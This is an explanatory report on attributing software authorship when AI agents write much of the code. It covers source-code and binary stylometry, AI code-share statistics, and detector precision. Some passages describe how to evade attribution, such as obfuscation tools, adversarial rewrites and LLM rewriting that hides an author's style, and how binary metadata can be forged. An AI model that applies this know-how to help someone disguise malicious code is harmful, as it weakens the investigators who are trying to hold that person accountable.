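# Identifying who built software when AI agents write the code

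## What code forensics tries to establish, and what AI agents change

Code forensics tries to find out where a program came from by examining the program. An analyst may have the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, or only a binary, the machine-code file that a compiler produces from source code. In either case, the analyst looks for traces of whoever made it, such as variable names, line layout or a preference for one kind of loop. Linking code to its origin is called attribution. Its best-known branch, code stylometry, infers who wrote code from measurable habits of style, much as literary scholars have used counts of common words to work out who wrote an anonymous essay.

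Researchers developed these methods on code written by people. A growing share of code now comes from coding agents, which are language models (AI systems that produce text, including code) with tools to edit files, run tests and submit changes with little human input. The person who directs an agent and decides what it builds is its operator. An operator may not have written any of the finished program, so "who built it?" can have several correct answers.

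### Five questions in one

The question covers at least five narrower ones. Different people ask them, for different reasons.

- Which individual wrote the code? Courts face this in copyright disputes, universities in plagiarism cases and prosecutors in criminal ones. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, add uses inside companies, such as finding the person best placed to fix a bug or spotting a change that an insider had no authority to make.
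- Which group does the code belong to? Malware investigators want to know whether a new sample comes from a threat actor (a person or group that carries out cyberattacks) whom they already track. They can answer without naming anybody.
- How many people worked on it, and how skilled were they? Investigators use the answer to judge how well funded an opponent is. The inference can go badly wrong, as it did with VoidLink, a malware framework that investigators first took for a team's work and later judged to be largely one person's, made with an AI agent.
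- Which model or agent produced it, if any did? Repository maintainers, who decide what enters a shared body of code, have to ask. Some popular open-source projects accept AI-written changes only on conditions, and *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) is a study of such policies.
- Who directed the work? Companies that run AI models ask this when somebody uses a model for fraud or intrusion. They can close an account or report a person, and they can do neither to a piece of code.

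*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into five tasks: identifying a human author, profiling an author's traits, telling human work from a model's, detecting work that a human and a model wrote together, and naming the model. Finding the operator is not among them, because all five concern whose habits shaped the text, and an operator may have shaped none of it. The paper compares naming the model to tracing a photograph back to the camera that took it, which would not identify the photographer either.

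### The chain from person to program, and where it breaks

Code authorship attribution, as Dipongkor and colleagues put it, rests on the assumption that each developer has a unique coding style that a classifier can learn. This depends on four conditions. The person has coding habits from training and practice. They type the code themselves, so it reflects those habits. Enough of the habits survive editing (and compiling, where only a binary is available) to leave a pattern in the program. Finally, an analyst has other programs by the same person and can compare the patterns. In practice, analysts collect code by known authors, turn each sample into a list of measurements, train a classifier on the lists, and run it on the disputed sample.

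The chain was known to be imperfect. Style guides and linters (programs that enforce rules on layout and naming) make colleagues' code look alike, and code review and pair programming make it harder to tell who wrote which line. Still, there was a person at every keyboard. This also supported the inferences about size and skill, because a large, polished program took people many hours of skilled work.

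With a coding agent, the chain runs from operator to model to agent software to code. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the model chooses most of the code's wording. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measures how people and Claude divide the decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and assigned each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which language to use and which commands to run).

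Stylometry draws almost all its evidence from execution decisions, such as names, layout and the structure of a function, which the operator now tends to leave to the model. The 20% figure may overstate the operator's part, because it covers only interactive sessions, in which a person typically sent about four messages. The researchers excluded non-interactive use, which they describe as a substantial share of activity. A person has fewer chances to intervene in that kind of use.

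Expertise does not put more of the operator's own writing into the code. In the same data, a message from a novice typically set off about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while a message from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. "Expert" here means that the person knew the subject of the task, whatever their programming skill. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. Among sessions that changed code, people in software occupations reached a verified success, such as passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Working code is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a trained programmer was involved.

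The agent's software supplies the standing instructions sent to the model with each request, the tools for editing and testing, and often a template for describing the finished change, so two agents that run the same model can submit work that looks different. Some agents add a commit trailer, a labelled line such as "Co-Authored-By" at the end of the message that accompanies a commit (a recorded change to a code repository). Claude Code also loads context from the project when a session starts, so a repository's own conventions can influence the code.

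There may be more than one agent between the operator and the code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, described the company's engineers as "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". One operator can thus produce work that would once have taken a team. A single model also writes code for many operators, 235,000 in Anthropic's sample alone, so correctly identifying the model does little to narrow down the person.

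The operator's decisions are mostly about the program's purpose, its features and when it is good enough. These choices also leave traces, though the traces are harder to count than indentation. The operator may still edit the code by hand. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-generated code in public repositories, contrasts laboratory experiments, where researchers know the code's origin because they generated it, with real projects, where human and AI code are often mixed and developers do not always say that they used AI.

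### How much code AI writes

How far these problems reach depends on how common AI-written code is. The answer differs between the leading AI companies and everybody else.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most carefully described figure from an AI company. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company also says that its attribution pipeline has gaps, and that the unattributed lines include auto-generated code that no human wrote by hand. So even a company that makes the model, runs the agent and owns the repository cannot say exactly which lines came from which source,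 and an outside analyst has far less information to work with.

Definitions have already caused one dispute. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was writing 90% of the code there. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* rejected the claim as untrue at the time.

At Google, Pichai put the share of new code that AI generates and engineers approve at 75% in April 2026. It had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Some companies that do not build leading models have gone a long way too. The payments company Stripe, by the account in *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. (A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits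 into a repository.)

The broadest count of agent-drafted software comes from GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests there in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests that month, about six times the March number. Because that number rose much faster than the agents' share, the total number of pull requests must have more than doubled in half a year. These figures are for proposed changes rather than lines of code, and a person may have rewritten an agent's draft before anyone merged it.

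DX, a company that measures the work of software teams, surveys developers about their use of AI. Its *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* (2026) averages estimates from developers at more than 400 companies, and puts the share of code written by AI at 52.7% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 34% in the first quarter and 24% at the end of 2025. DX's earlier report on the first quarter gave "close to 30%", so the series is accurate to within a few points at best. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) explains that the company interprets these figures as the proportion of coding work people hand to AI, not as a literal measure of code.

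In a survey of developers who already used AI at work by Sonar, a code-quality company, those who answered the question estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with Google's figure and a survey of managers, and its conclusion that averaging them would not give a share for the industry seems right. Daniotti and colleagues, cited in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), based an older estimate on the commits of 170,000 developers instead of on opinions. They put AI's share of Python functions by US contributors at about 29–30% by the end of 2024.

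The share of new code written by AI varies across the software industry. At the companies closest to the technology, it is three quarters or more. Elsewhere it may be around half by developers' own estimates, with wide variation between teams. An analyst therefore cannot safely assume that an unfamiliar file has a human author or that it has an AI one.

### Terms for judging a method

Published accuracy figures for attribution are often very high. Whether they carry over to an investigation depends on how the researchers set the test.

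In closed-set attribution, the analyst chooses among known candidates, for example by deciding which of eight students wrote a homework assignment. Open-set attribution also allows that the author is none of them. Bisztray and colleagues' experiments on identifying which model wrote a program are closed-set, with programs from eight models. A classifier of this sort can't output "none of these", so it will assign a program from a ninth model to one of the eight. Malware investigators rarely have a complete list of suspects, so their problem is nearly always open-set.

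Prevalence is the share of the examined items that really belong to the class sought. If agents wrote 20 of 1,000 pull requests, the prevalence of agent-written ones is 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that the detector flagged correctly: if it flags 50 pull requests and agents wrote 40 of them, precision is 80%. Precision falls as prevalence falls, and the arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the prevalence, *t* the share of true cases that the detector catches and *f* the share of other items that it flags by mistake. Then

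precision = (*p* × *t*) / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

A detector's precision depends on what share of the pull requests it checks were written by agents. Suppose a detector catches 90% of agent-written pull requests and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If agents wrote 40% of pull requests, close to GitHub's September figure, the detector would correctly flag 360 out of every 1,000 and wrongly flag 30, a precision of 92%. If agents wrote 2%, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, a precision of 27%.

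If agents instead write 90% of the code, human work is rare, and this detector would label as human 95 pull requests written by people and 90 written by agents. Its "human" label would be right about half the time.

ROC AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random true case above a random false one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 scores a random agent-written function above a random human-written one nine times in ten. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how often a flag is correct. The detector in the example could well have an AUC of 0.98, and at a prevalence of 2% most of its flags would still be wrong.

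How does stylometry identify a programmer, and how much of that evidence survives compilation or the use of an AI assistant? Can an analyst tell which model wrote a piece of code, or recognise an agent's changes in a real repository? Does agent-written code still reveal anything about the size and skill of the team behind it? Can company records, signatures and labels provide a lead to the operator when the code does not?

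## How source-code stylometry identifies a programmer

Two programmers who solve the same problem rarely write the same code. The C++ functions below both count the numbers in a list that exceed a limit.

```cpp
int countAbove(int values[], int length, int limit)
{
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
    {
        if (values[i] > limit)
        {
            count++;
        }
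    }
    return count;
}
```

```cpp
int cnt(int *a, int n, int k) {
	int r = 0;
	while (n--) r += a[n] > k ? 1 : 0;
	return r;
}
```

Researchers call measurable differences like these features, and they usually sort them into layout, word choice ("lexical" features) and syntax.

| Kind of feature | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Opening brace on its own line; indents with spaces | Opening brace at the end of a line; indents with tabs |
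| Word choice | Whole words as names (`values`, `limit`); uses `for` and `if` | Mostly single letters (`a`, `k`); uses `while` and the short conditional `? :` |
| Length and nesting | 12 lines; a condition inside a loop | 5 lines; one loop with nothing nested in it |
| Syntax | The loop contains an if statement, which contains an increment | The loop contains an assignment, which contains a conditional expression |

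The syntax row refers to the abstract syntax tree, which represents a program as a tree of its grammatical parts. The function is at the top, its statements branch off below, and names and numbers form the leaves. The tree omits spaces, line breaks and comments. Running an automatic formatter on the second programmer's code would therefore change the layout row but not the syntax row.

Both programmers' habits here are common, so identification depends on measuring many habits at once, across several code samples from each person.

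### From samples to a name

*De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) set out the version of the method that later researchers build on. The team collected nine files from each candidate, averaging 70 lines each, and used eight for training and one for testing. When they varied the number of files from two to 14, accuracy stopped improving at nine.

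A parser then turns each file into syntax trees. An ordinary compiler can do this only for complete programs, but investigators often have only fragments. The team therefore used Joern, a "fuzzy" parser that builds trees for the parts it can interpret and skips the rest.

Next, software measures the features of each file, which numbered about 120,000 in a set of 250 authors. Roughly 55,000 were frequencies of individual words, and about 45,000 were frequencies of pairs of connected parts in the syntax tree, such as an if statement and its condition. These pairs separated authors better than any other type of feature, and in most cases they did about as well alone as the full set. For some syntax features, the software also gives rarer tree parts more weight by multiplying a part's frequency by the number of authors in the data divided by the number who use that part. A part used by ten of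 250 authors has a weight of 25, while one used by all of them has a weight of 1.

Most of the 120,000 features are useless or worse, because a rare word can occur in one person's files by chance. The team kept only the features with a positive information gain:

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the author before checking feature M, and H(A | M) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 250 equally likely authors, H(A) is log₂ 250, or about 8 bits. Suppose half of them always put the opening brace on its own line and the other half never do. Checking the brace then halves the list of candidates, a gain of one bit. Eight such habits would be enough to single out one person in 250 if they were perfectly consistent and independent. Real habits are not, so the classifier needs many more. The team's final set had 928 features, of which 44% were syntactic, 1%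 were layout features and the rest were lexical.

The classifier was a random forest. It consists of many decision trees (unrelated to syntax trees), each of which is a series of questions about features that ends in the name of an author. Every decision tree learns from a random selection of the training files and considers only a random handful of features at each question, so the trees make different mistakes. To score an unknown file, the analyst runs it through all 300 trees and counts the votes:

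P(author *i*) = trees that vote for author *i* / 300

The author with the most votes is the answer, and the share of votes serves as a measure of confidence.

### The founding result

The samples came from Google Code Jam, an annual programming contest in which participants all work on the same problems. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues chose it to separate style from subject matter. In an ordinary project, one person may write the user interface and another the network code, and a classifier could tell them apart by topic alone. In the main experiment, the classifier was trained on solutions to eight problems and tested on whether it could identify who wrote solutions to a ninth.

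| Test | Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C++, same nine problems, 2014 contest | 250 | 95% |
| C++, same nine problems, 2012 contest | 250 | 97% |
| C++, mixed problems from several years | 250 | 98% |
| C++, mixed problems from several years | 1,600 | 93% |
| Python, same nine problems, syntax features only | 23 | 88% |
| Python, syntax features only | 229 | 54% |

A random guess would be right 0.4% of the time among 250 people and 0.06% among 1,600. The largest earlier experiment the team found had 46 programmers and an accuracy of 67%. As a check, the team applied the features they had selected on the 2014 data to the 2012 contest, and the features worked just as well on different people and problems.

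The best-known accuracy figure, 98%, needs the most care because it comes from mixed problems, where the classifier may have recognised the problem as well as the programmer. For 1,600 programmers, the paper's abstract gives 94%, but its results give 92.83%. Accuracy for Python is much lower, partly because the team used fewer kinds of feature for that language.

Programmers were easier to identify when they were more skilled and when the problems were harder. Among 62 contestants who solved 14 problems, accuracy was 99% on the seven harder ones and 96% on the seven easier ones. Among 62 contestants who solved only the seven easier ones, it was 91%. A difficult problem leaves more room for personal choices, and more advanced programmers may have more settled habits.

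### Where style resides

Layout is the most visible part of style and the easiest to remove. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested how much the other features matter by leaving some out. With 62 contestants, accuracy in identifying the author was 98% with all features, 96% with syntax features alone, and 89% without syntax features.

Researchers ran code from 20 programmers through Stunnix, a commercial tool that disguises code by renaming everything and stripping out comments and spaces. They could still identify the programmer with about 99% accuracy. A more drastic tool, Tigress, replaces each function with a small interpreter that runs a translated version of it. It cut accuracy from 96% to 67%, but the resulting code ran nine times slower and no person could maintain it. Those drawbacks would deter an open-source contributor, but a malware author might well accept them.

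Programmers rarely use tools like Tigress, but many run a formatter every day. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification*, in the journal *PeerJ Computer Science*, measured how formatting and minification affect attribution. The researchers took Python contest entries by 59 people, ten files each, and made two altered copies. They made one with Black, a formatter that imposes a single layout on all code, and the other with Python Minifier, which deletes spaces and comments and shortens names. They then trained the same kind of neural network from scratch on each version, using six files per author for training, two for tuning and two for testing.

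Accuracy was 68% on the original files, 53% after formatting and 50% after minification, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The network scored 51% when trained on the original files' abstract syntax trees, which contain no layout.

The last three figures show fairly well which parts of code carry style. Formatting removed more than a fifth of the correct attributions, so layout helps identify the author. Minification makes code almost unreadable to a person, yet it lowered accuracy by only another three points, or about three of the 118 test files, which is too few to rank the two treatments. About half of the authors remained identifiable from choices that neither tool changes, such as the kind of loop or the order of operations.

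The result is limited because the network always trained on code that had gone through the same tool as the test files, while an investigator may have only unformatted samples to compare with a formatted file. The team also left out comments, which reflect personal habits too. Other processes can change code more than a formatter does. Compilers remove variable names and may alter a program's structure (*When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, 2015), and a language model asked to rewrite a function can replace its structure while keeping it readable.

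### Language models as attributors

A hand-made list of features leaves out whatever its makers did not think to measure. Language models trained on large amounts of code have learned many of its patterns, and in 2025 two teams tested whether that helps identify human authors.

Dipongkor and colleagues fine-tuned seven code models, training them further on samples labelled with their authors. Their six datasets held about 12,000 samples by 463 developers. Accuracy averaged 96% on the five datasets from Code Jam and GitHub. The sixth had 198 authors and came from LeetCode, a site for practising short programming puzzles. On that dataset, the best model reached 74%, while an earlier neural network trained only on the labelled samples reached 32%.

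Short samples caused many of the errors. The best model identified the programmer correctly for half of the LeetCode solutions of up to 50 tokens (the word fragments and symbols that a model reads) and for 82% of those of 501 to 1,000 tokens. The team recommends using at least 200 tokens. Errors were also common on puzzles with one obviously good solution, because most people write nearly the same code for them. The models averaged 64% accuracy on C++ and 94% on C#, which the team attributes to C++ solutions being more alike. However, only four of the developers wrote in C#, so the models had far fewer people to choose from.

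In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked general-purpose models, with no additional training, whether the same person wrote two pieces of contest code. Half of the 200 pairs shared an author. The best models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, were right about 89% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised only seven or eight of the 100 same-author pairs, while the smallest Llama 2 model answered "same" almost every time. GPT-4o did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model from the same developer, so newer models may do better still.

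The team then repeated the task with 500 C++ authors on GitHub, using one reference sample each. The samples were too long to fit in a single request, so they ran a tournament in which the model compared the unknown file with groups of up to 12 candidates and picked the closest match in each group. This reduced the field from 500 to 42, then to four, then to one. GPT-4o named the right author 66% of the time and Gemini 65%. Among 686 Java authors, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time and Gemini 50%. Each identification cost about $1.60 or less. The GitHub files dated from May to October 2024, so the models had probably not seen them in training. The files came from repositories with a single contributor, so an author's files may share a subject as well as a style.

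For an investigator, the important change is that prompting a model directly takes less preparation. Caliskan-Islam's method needs several files from every suspect and a new classifier for each list of suspects, whereas prompting needs one file per suspect and no training. The result is harder to defend in court, though. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *MACAA* that a model prompted directly can invent its reasons and rarely leaves evidence that others can audit. They propose separate agents for layout, word choice, syntax and programming patterns, with a coordinator that weighs their findings.

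### Weaknesses that predate AI

All of these results come from code that researchers selected for their studies. Applying the results to a real case raises five difficulties, whether or not AI is involved.

Programming contest entries are complete programs, each written by one person who follows no house style. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) reviewed 47 studies published between 2012 and 2025 and found that the field relies heavily on a few benchmark datasets. Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues (2022), cited in *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification*, tested one method on both contest and GitHub code, and its accuracy was 95% for 100 contest authors and 60% for 100 GitHub authors.

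Dipongkor and colleagues did much better on GitHub code, with 96% accuracy for 66 C developers and 100% for 39 Java developers. But if each developer works mainly on one project, a classifier can score well by recognising the project instead of the developer, a problem that Code Jam avoids. An investigator should not rely on such scores to determine whether somebody wrote a program unlike their earlier work.

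Most studies use a closed set, meaning that the true author is always among the candidates. *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015), a post about the Code Jam research from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, limits the results to a closed set, although its title is broader. It gives the example that if investigators had a list of people who might be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin, they could compare Bitcoin's code with samples from each.

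For criminal investigations, the closed list is probably the most serious weakness. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues proposed rejecting any answer that receives less than 15% of the trees' votes. In a test with 30 known programmers, this rule rejected all 420 files by 30 outsiders, but the strongest wrong match received 44 of 300 votes, one short of the threshold. With more suspects or less uniform code, some outsiders would very likely pass.

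Another reply is to ask "did this person write it?" rather than "which of these people wrote it?" Researchers call this verification. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) notes that verification can answer "no" without naming someone else. In a verification test by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, the classifier recognised all of the suspect's own files but also assigned her 18% of the files by a programmer it had never seen. At those rates, if an investigator tested 100 files and the suspect had written five, the test would flag those five and about 17 others, so only about 23% of the flagged files would be hers.

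General-purpose language models do not solve this problem. Choi and colleagues also gave models small groups of candidate authors and allowed "none of these" as an answer. When the true author of a Java file was absent from the group, GPT-4o still named one of the candidates in more than 80 of 100 cases in most versions of the test.

*Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (Ravich and Fire, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that verification can work on real projects. The study used 398,505 commits to the Linux kernel by 4,474 developers over 21 years. Tested only on developers who were not in its training data, the model achieved a ROC AUC of 0.93 for judging whether two commits came from the same person. Much of the signal came from the commit messages, which are ordinary prose, so this figure overstates how well the model would do with code alone.

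Ravich and Fire use the score to decide which commits a person should check first. In 2021 an attacker slipped two malicious commits into the PHP programming language's source code under trusted developers' names. The system placed both within about the top 1% of the review queue when applied to that history. The evidence supports this more modest use better than it supports identifying a culprit.

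**Several authors in one file.** The 2015 experiments did not cover files with several authors, which are normal in professional software. Dividing such a file by author leaves fragments that carry little style. Dauber and colleagues (2019) applied the 2015 method to C snippets averaging 4.9 lines and got 48.8% accuracy. To compensate for the short snippets, they averaged the predictions for several snippets by the same unknown person. That works when a repository records which account submitted each change. A stolen or leaked file usually arrives without that history, so the problem remains largely unsolved for those files.

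Uncertainty about authorship also affects the data that researchers learn from. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues could not confirm that every contestant wrote their own entries. In the student-code study, the labels identify accounts, and nobody had independently verified that each account's code was written by one person.

A programmer's style changes over time as they pick up new habits and languages. The study of such drift in writing is called stylochronometry. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found 25 contestants who appeared, from their usernames and countries, to have entered in both 2012 and 2014. A classifier trained on their 2012 files named the right author for 24 of 25 files from 2014. This suggests that drift is a minor problem over two years, but the sample is small and doesn't show the effect of a job change or a ten-year gap. Ravich and Fire account for drift by comparing each new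 commit with recent work from the same account, which requires a steady supply of such work.

**Deliberate disguise and imitation.** A programmer may try to hide their own style or copy someone else's. In 2015 Caliskan-Islam and colleagues considered an attacker who pads a file with dummy code in another person's style, and thought that an analyst who looked at the file would easily notice. A later, subtler attack by Quiring and colleagues (cited by Dipongkor and colleagues) automatically searched for small changes that leave a program's behaviour intact, and cut a classifier's accuracy from 88% to 1%.

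Dipongkor's team responded by testing their own fine-tuned models. They had GPT-4o make one change at a time to LeetCode solutions, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and kept only the altered programs that still worked. A single change misled the most accurate model 29% of the time and the most robust one 16% of the time. The most robust model had been pretrained to treat renamed or reordered versions of a program as equivalent. These attacks used no knowledge of the models' internals. An attacker with partial access to a model's internals succeeded about 72% of the time just by renaming variables.

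Hiding one's own coding style appears to be much easier than imitating someone else's. Choi and colleagues gave models pairs of programs by the same person, with one program in each pair rewritten to hide its author. GPT-4o recognised 32 of 100 pairs as one person's work with the simplest prompt, compared with 84 when the code was unaltered. When the researchers instead rewrote one person's program to resemble another's, GPT-4o still judged 88 of 100 pairs to be by different people, though this may partly reflect a tendency to answer "different" whenever code looks odd. Warning the model that the code might have been altered raised its best overall score from 66% to 70% (guessing would give 50%). The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence of innocence if the suspect had reason to hide.

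## What remains of authorship in a compiled program

Malware investigators usually have only a binary, and compilation removes most of the layout and naming habits that source-code stylometry relies on. Some traces of the programmer survive, and researchers have used them to identify individuals in experiments. Analysts who track hacking groups mostly use other traces, which attackers can forge.

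### What compilation discards and keeps

A processor doesn't need comments, spacing or the names of local variables, so the compiler drops them. Function names may remain in a symbol table, a list that other tools use to locate parts of the file, but a developer can remove, or "strip", the table with one command. The program still needs its constants, the text it displays and its calls to library functions (ready-made routines for jobs such as printing), so these usually survive. Its control flow, the pattern of loops and decisions, survives in part, depending on the optimisation setting, which controls how far the compiler rewrites the program to make it faster.

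*Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025) follows a small C program through optimisation. The program below works the same way.

```c
/* even rounds earn points, odd rounds cost one */
static int score(int points, int rounds) {
    for (; rounds > 0; rounds--) {
        if (rounds % 2 == 0)
            points += 2 * rounds;
        else
            points -= 1;
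    }
    return points;
}

int main(int argc, char **argv) {
    int start = atoi(argv[1]);
    printf("%d\n", score(start, 3));
    return 0;
}
```

The programmer chose to write a separate function, to count downwards and to test for even numbers. An optimising compiler can erase all these choices.

1. Inlining: the compiler copies the body of `score` into `main` in place of the call, and the separate function disappears.
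2. Loop unrolling: `rounds` always starts at 3, so the compiler replaces the loop with three copies of its body, for rounds 3, 2 and 1.
3. Constant folding: the compiler works out in advance everything that depends only on known numbers. Round 3 costs one point, round 2 earns four and round 1 costs one. The compiler then deletes the tests for even numbers, because it already knows the answers.

The compiler can merge the remaining −1, +4 and −1 into a single instruction that adds 2. A programmer who had written `start + 2` could end up with the same binary. The binary still contains the calls to `atoi` (which turns text into a number) and `printf`, along with the format text `"%d\n"`.

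This is an extreme case, because the number of rounds is fixed when the program is compiled. If the user typed in that number, the binary would still need a loop. With optimisation switched off, the binary would keep the function, the loop and the test much as the programmer wrote them.

### From machine code to a name

*When Coding Style Survives Compilation* is the best-known attempt to identify programmers from binaries. Its four-step method is similar to that of the 2015 Code Jam study of source code, which had the same lead author, Aylin Caliskan.

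1. Disassemble the binary, which means turning its bytes back into readable processor instructions. The team used two disassemblers. One, ndisasm, decodes the file from the first byte to the last. The other, radare2, can interpret the file's structure, so it can find functions and map their control flow. Single instructions and short sequences of them become features.
2. Decompile it, which means reconstructing C-like source code. The result is bulky: 70 lines of original code became about 900. The fuzzy parser from the 2015 study then turns this code into abstract syntax trees.
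3. Select features. Binaries by 100 programmers produced about 705,000 features, and a classifier that used all of them was right only about 30% of the time. Keeping those with information gain left fewer than 2,000 and raised accuracy to 90%. Removing features that largely duplicated one another left 53 and raised it to 96%.
4. Classify with a random forest, this time of 500 decision trees.

In the same kind of test as the source-code study, the classifier attributed 99% of files correctly with 20 candidate programmers, 96% with 100 and 83% with 600. With 100 candidates, the compiler's strongest optimisation setting lowered accuracy to 89%, and stripping the symbol table lowered it to about 72%. On GitHub code by 50 programmers, accuracy was 65%.

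In a study by Caliskan and colleagues, compilation changed programmers' style in fairly regular ways, so much of the information survived in another form. The features of each original source file were not very similar to those of its decompiled version, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 1 means identical. But when the team trained a model to predict the original features from the decompiled ones, its predictions scored 0.81 against the originals.

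The experiments assume that an analyst knows which compiler and settings produced the binary and has code samples from every suspect, compiled the same way. They also assume one author per program. Xiaozhu Meng, whose work Ali and colleagues review, dropped that last assumption and tried to attribute each small block of machine code. With 282 authors, the method identified the right one 52% of the time. Caliskan's team didn't test heavily disguised programs, which are common in malware, and thought stylistic analysis unlikely to provide a "smoking gun" in such programs.

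### What the replication found

Ali and colleagues repeated the work with the original team's published code. The original team had withheld its data to protect the programmers' privacy, so Ali and colleagues built a similar dataset from Code Jam entries from 2008 to 2020.

| Test | Original | Replication | Replication, with ndisasm reading only code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 programmers, no optimisation | 99% | 82% | 68% |
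| 100 programmers, no optimisation | 96% | 63% | No result |
| 20 programmers, strongest optimisation | No result | 80% | 54% |

The last column results from a flaw the team found in the method. A binary contains both code and data, such as numbers, messages, file headers and the symbol table. Because ndisasm decodes every byte in order, it also turns the data into instructions. Ali and colleagues give the example of a program that stores the number 0x1234567890abcdef. On the processor they used, the bytes sit in memory in reverse order, and ndisasm decodes them as five instructions that the programmer didn't write, including a jump and one that does nothing.

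Text is affected too. Many of the most useful features involved instructions that ordinary programs almost never use, such as `arpl`, `insb` and `outsd`. The team traced these to the symbol table. In machine code for this type of processor, the three instructions have the same byte values as the letters *c*, *l* and *o*.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers examined the features that counted most for ten programmers, five the classifier had identified well and five it had got wrong. Of the 33 features that came from ndisasm, 29 were data misread as code. Six of the 29 came from the name of the source file, which the compiler had copied into the binary. One such name was `58808576_timics23.cpp`, a contest problem number followed by the contestant's username, so the classifier was partly identifying authors from labels that contained their names. Others came from the names of library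 functions or from text that a contestant used repeatedly, such as the file name `0.out`, which may well help to identify somebody but isn't coding style.

The flaw also explains why optimisation had seemed to do so little harm. Optimisation rewrites code but leaves names and messages alone, so the accuracy of a classifier that relied on them fell only from 82% to 80%. Once ndisasm processed only code, the strongest optimisation setting cut accuracy from 68% to 54%, which is closer to what the worked example suggests.

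Misread data cannot explain the whole gap between 96% and 63%, because both teams ran ndisasm on the entire file. The teams also studied different contestants, and accuracy ranged from 70% to 89% across five sets of 20 programmers. The published code lacked the second stage of feature selection, so Ali and colleagues kept 200 features, while Caliskan's team had kept 53, 35 of them from ndisasm. Caliskan's team knew that ndisasm could not tell code from data but expected the errors to do little damage. Without the original files, nobody can calculate how much of the 96% depended on those errors.

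Some style survives compilation, since 68% accuracy among 20 people is far above the 5% that guessing would give. But 68% is far too low to support an accusation, because about one attribution in three would be wrong even with the true author on the list. Ali and colleagues point out that a mistake could hurt someone with no connection to the program, for instance if a repressive government were looking for the author of a tool that evades censorship.

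There appears to be no published test of whether these methods can identify a human author when an AI assistant wrote some of the source code. The replication's programs were written before such assistants were widely used. Accuracy would probably fall further, because the source would contain less of the author's personal style and compilation would remove much of whatever remained. Identifying the AI model is a separate problem, and structural patterns may help with it, as *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) argues.

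### The clues that malware analysts use

Investigators usually want to link a program to a known group, though this is often a secondary goal. Saha (2025), in *Advanced Persistent Threats*, interviewed security practitioners and found that they cared more about how attackers operate than about which group was responsible. Investigators who do look for a group can use evidence besides style. SANS, a security training organisation, lists several of the clues below in a threat intelligence course and advises analysts to judge how credible each one is.

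| Clue | How it gets into the binary | What it may suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused code | A developer copies routines from earlier work | Two programs have the same maker | Both makers copied public code, or shared a supplier |
| Build path | Development software records the folder that holds debugging data | A username, project name or language | Anyone can edit or erase it |
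| Timestamp | The build software records the time | The order of versions | A developer can set any date |
| Language | Messages or settings are in the developer's language | Where the developer comes from | A developer can add text in another language |
| Compiler metadata | The build software lists the tools it used | Two files came from the same set-up | Anyone can copy the list from another file |

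Miller (2019), in *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details*, explains how build paths end up in compiled programs. When a Windows programmer compiles a project in its default debugging mode, the build tools create a separate file of debugging information and write that file's location into the program. In Miller's invented example, the location includes the folder `D:\smiller\projects\super_evil_stuff`. Miller also surveyed more than 10 million malware samples and found many paths that contained words such as "backdoor", "keylog" and "inject", and some that contained Chinese or Thai text. In a significant number of other samples, the space for the path held only zeros, possibly because somebody had wiped it.

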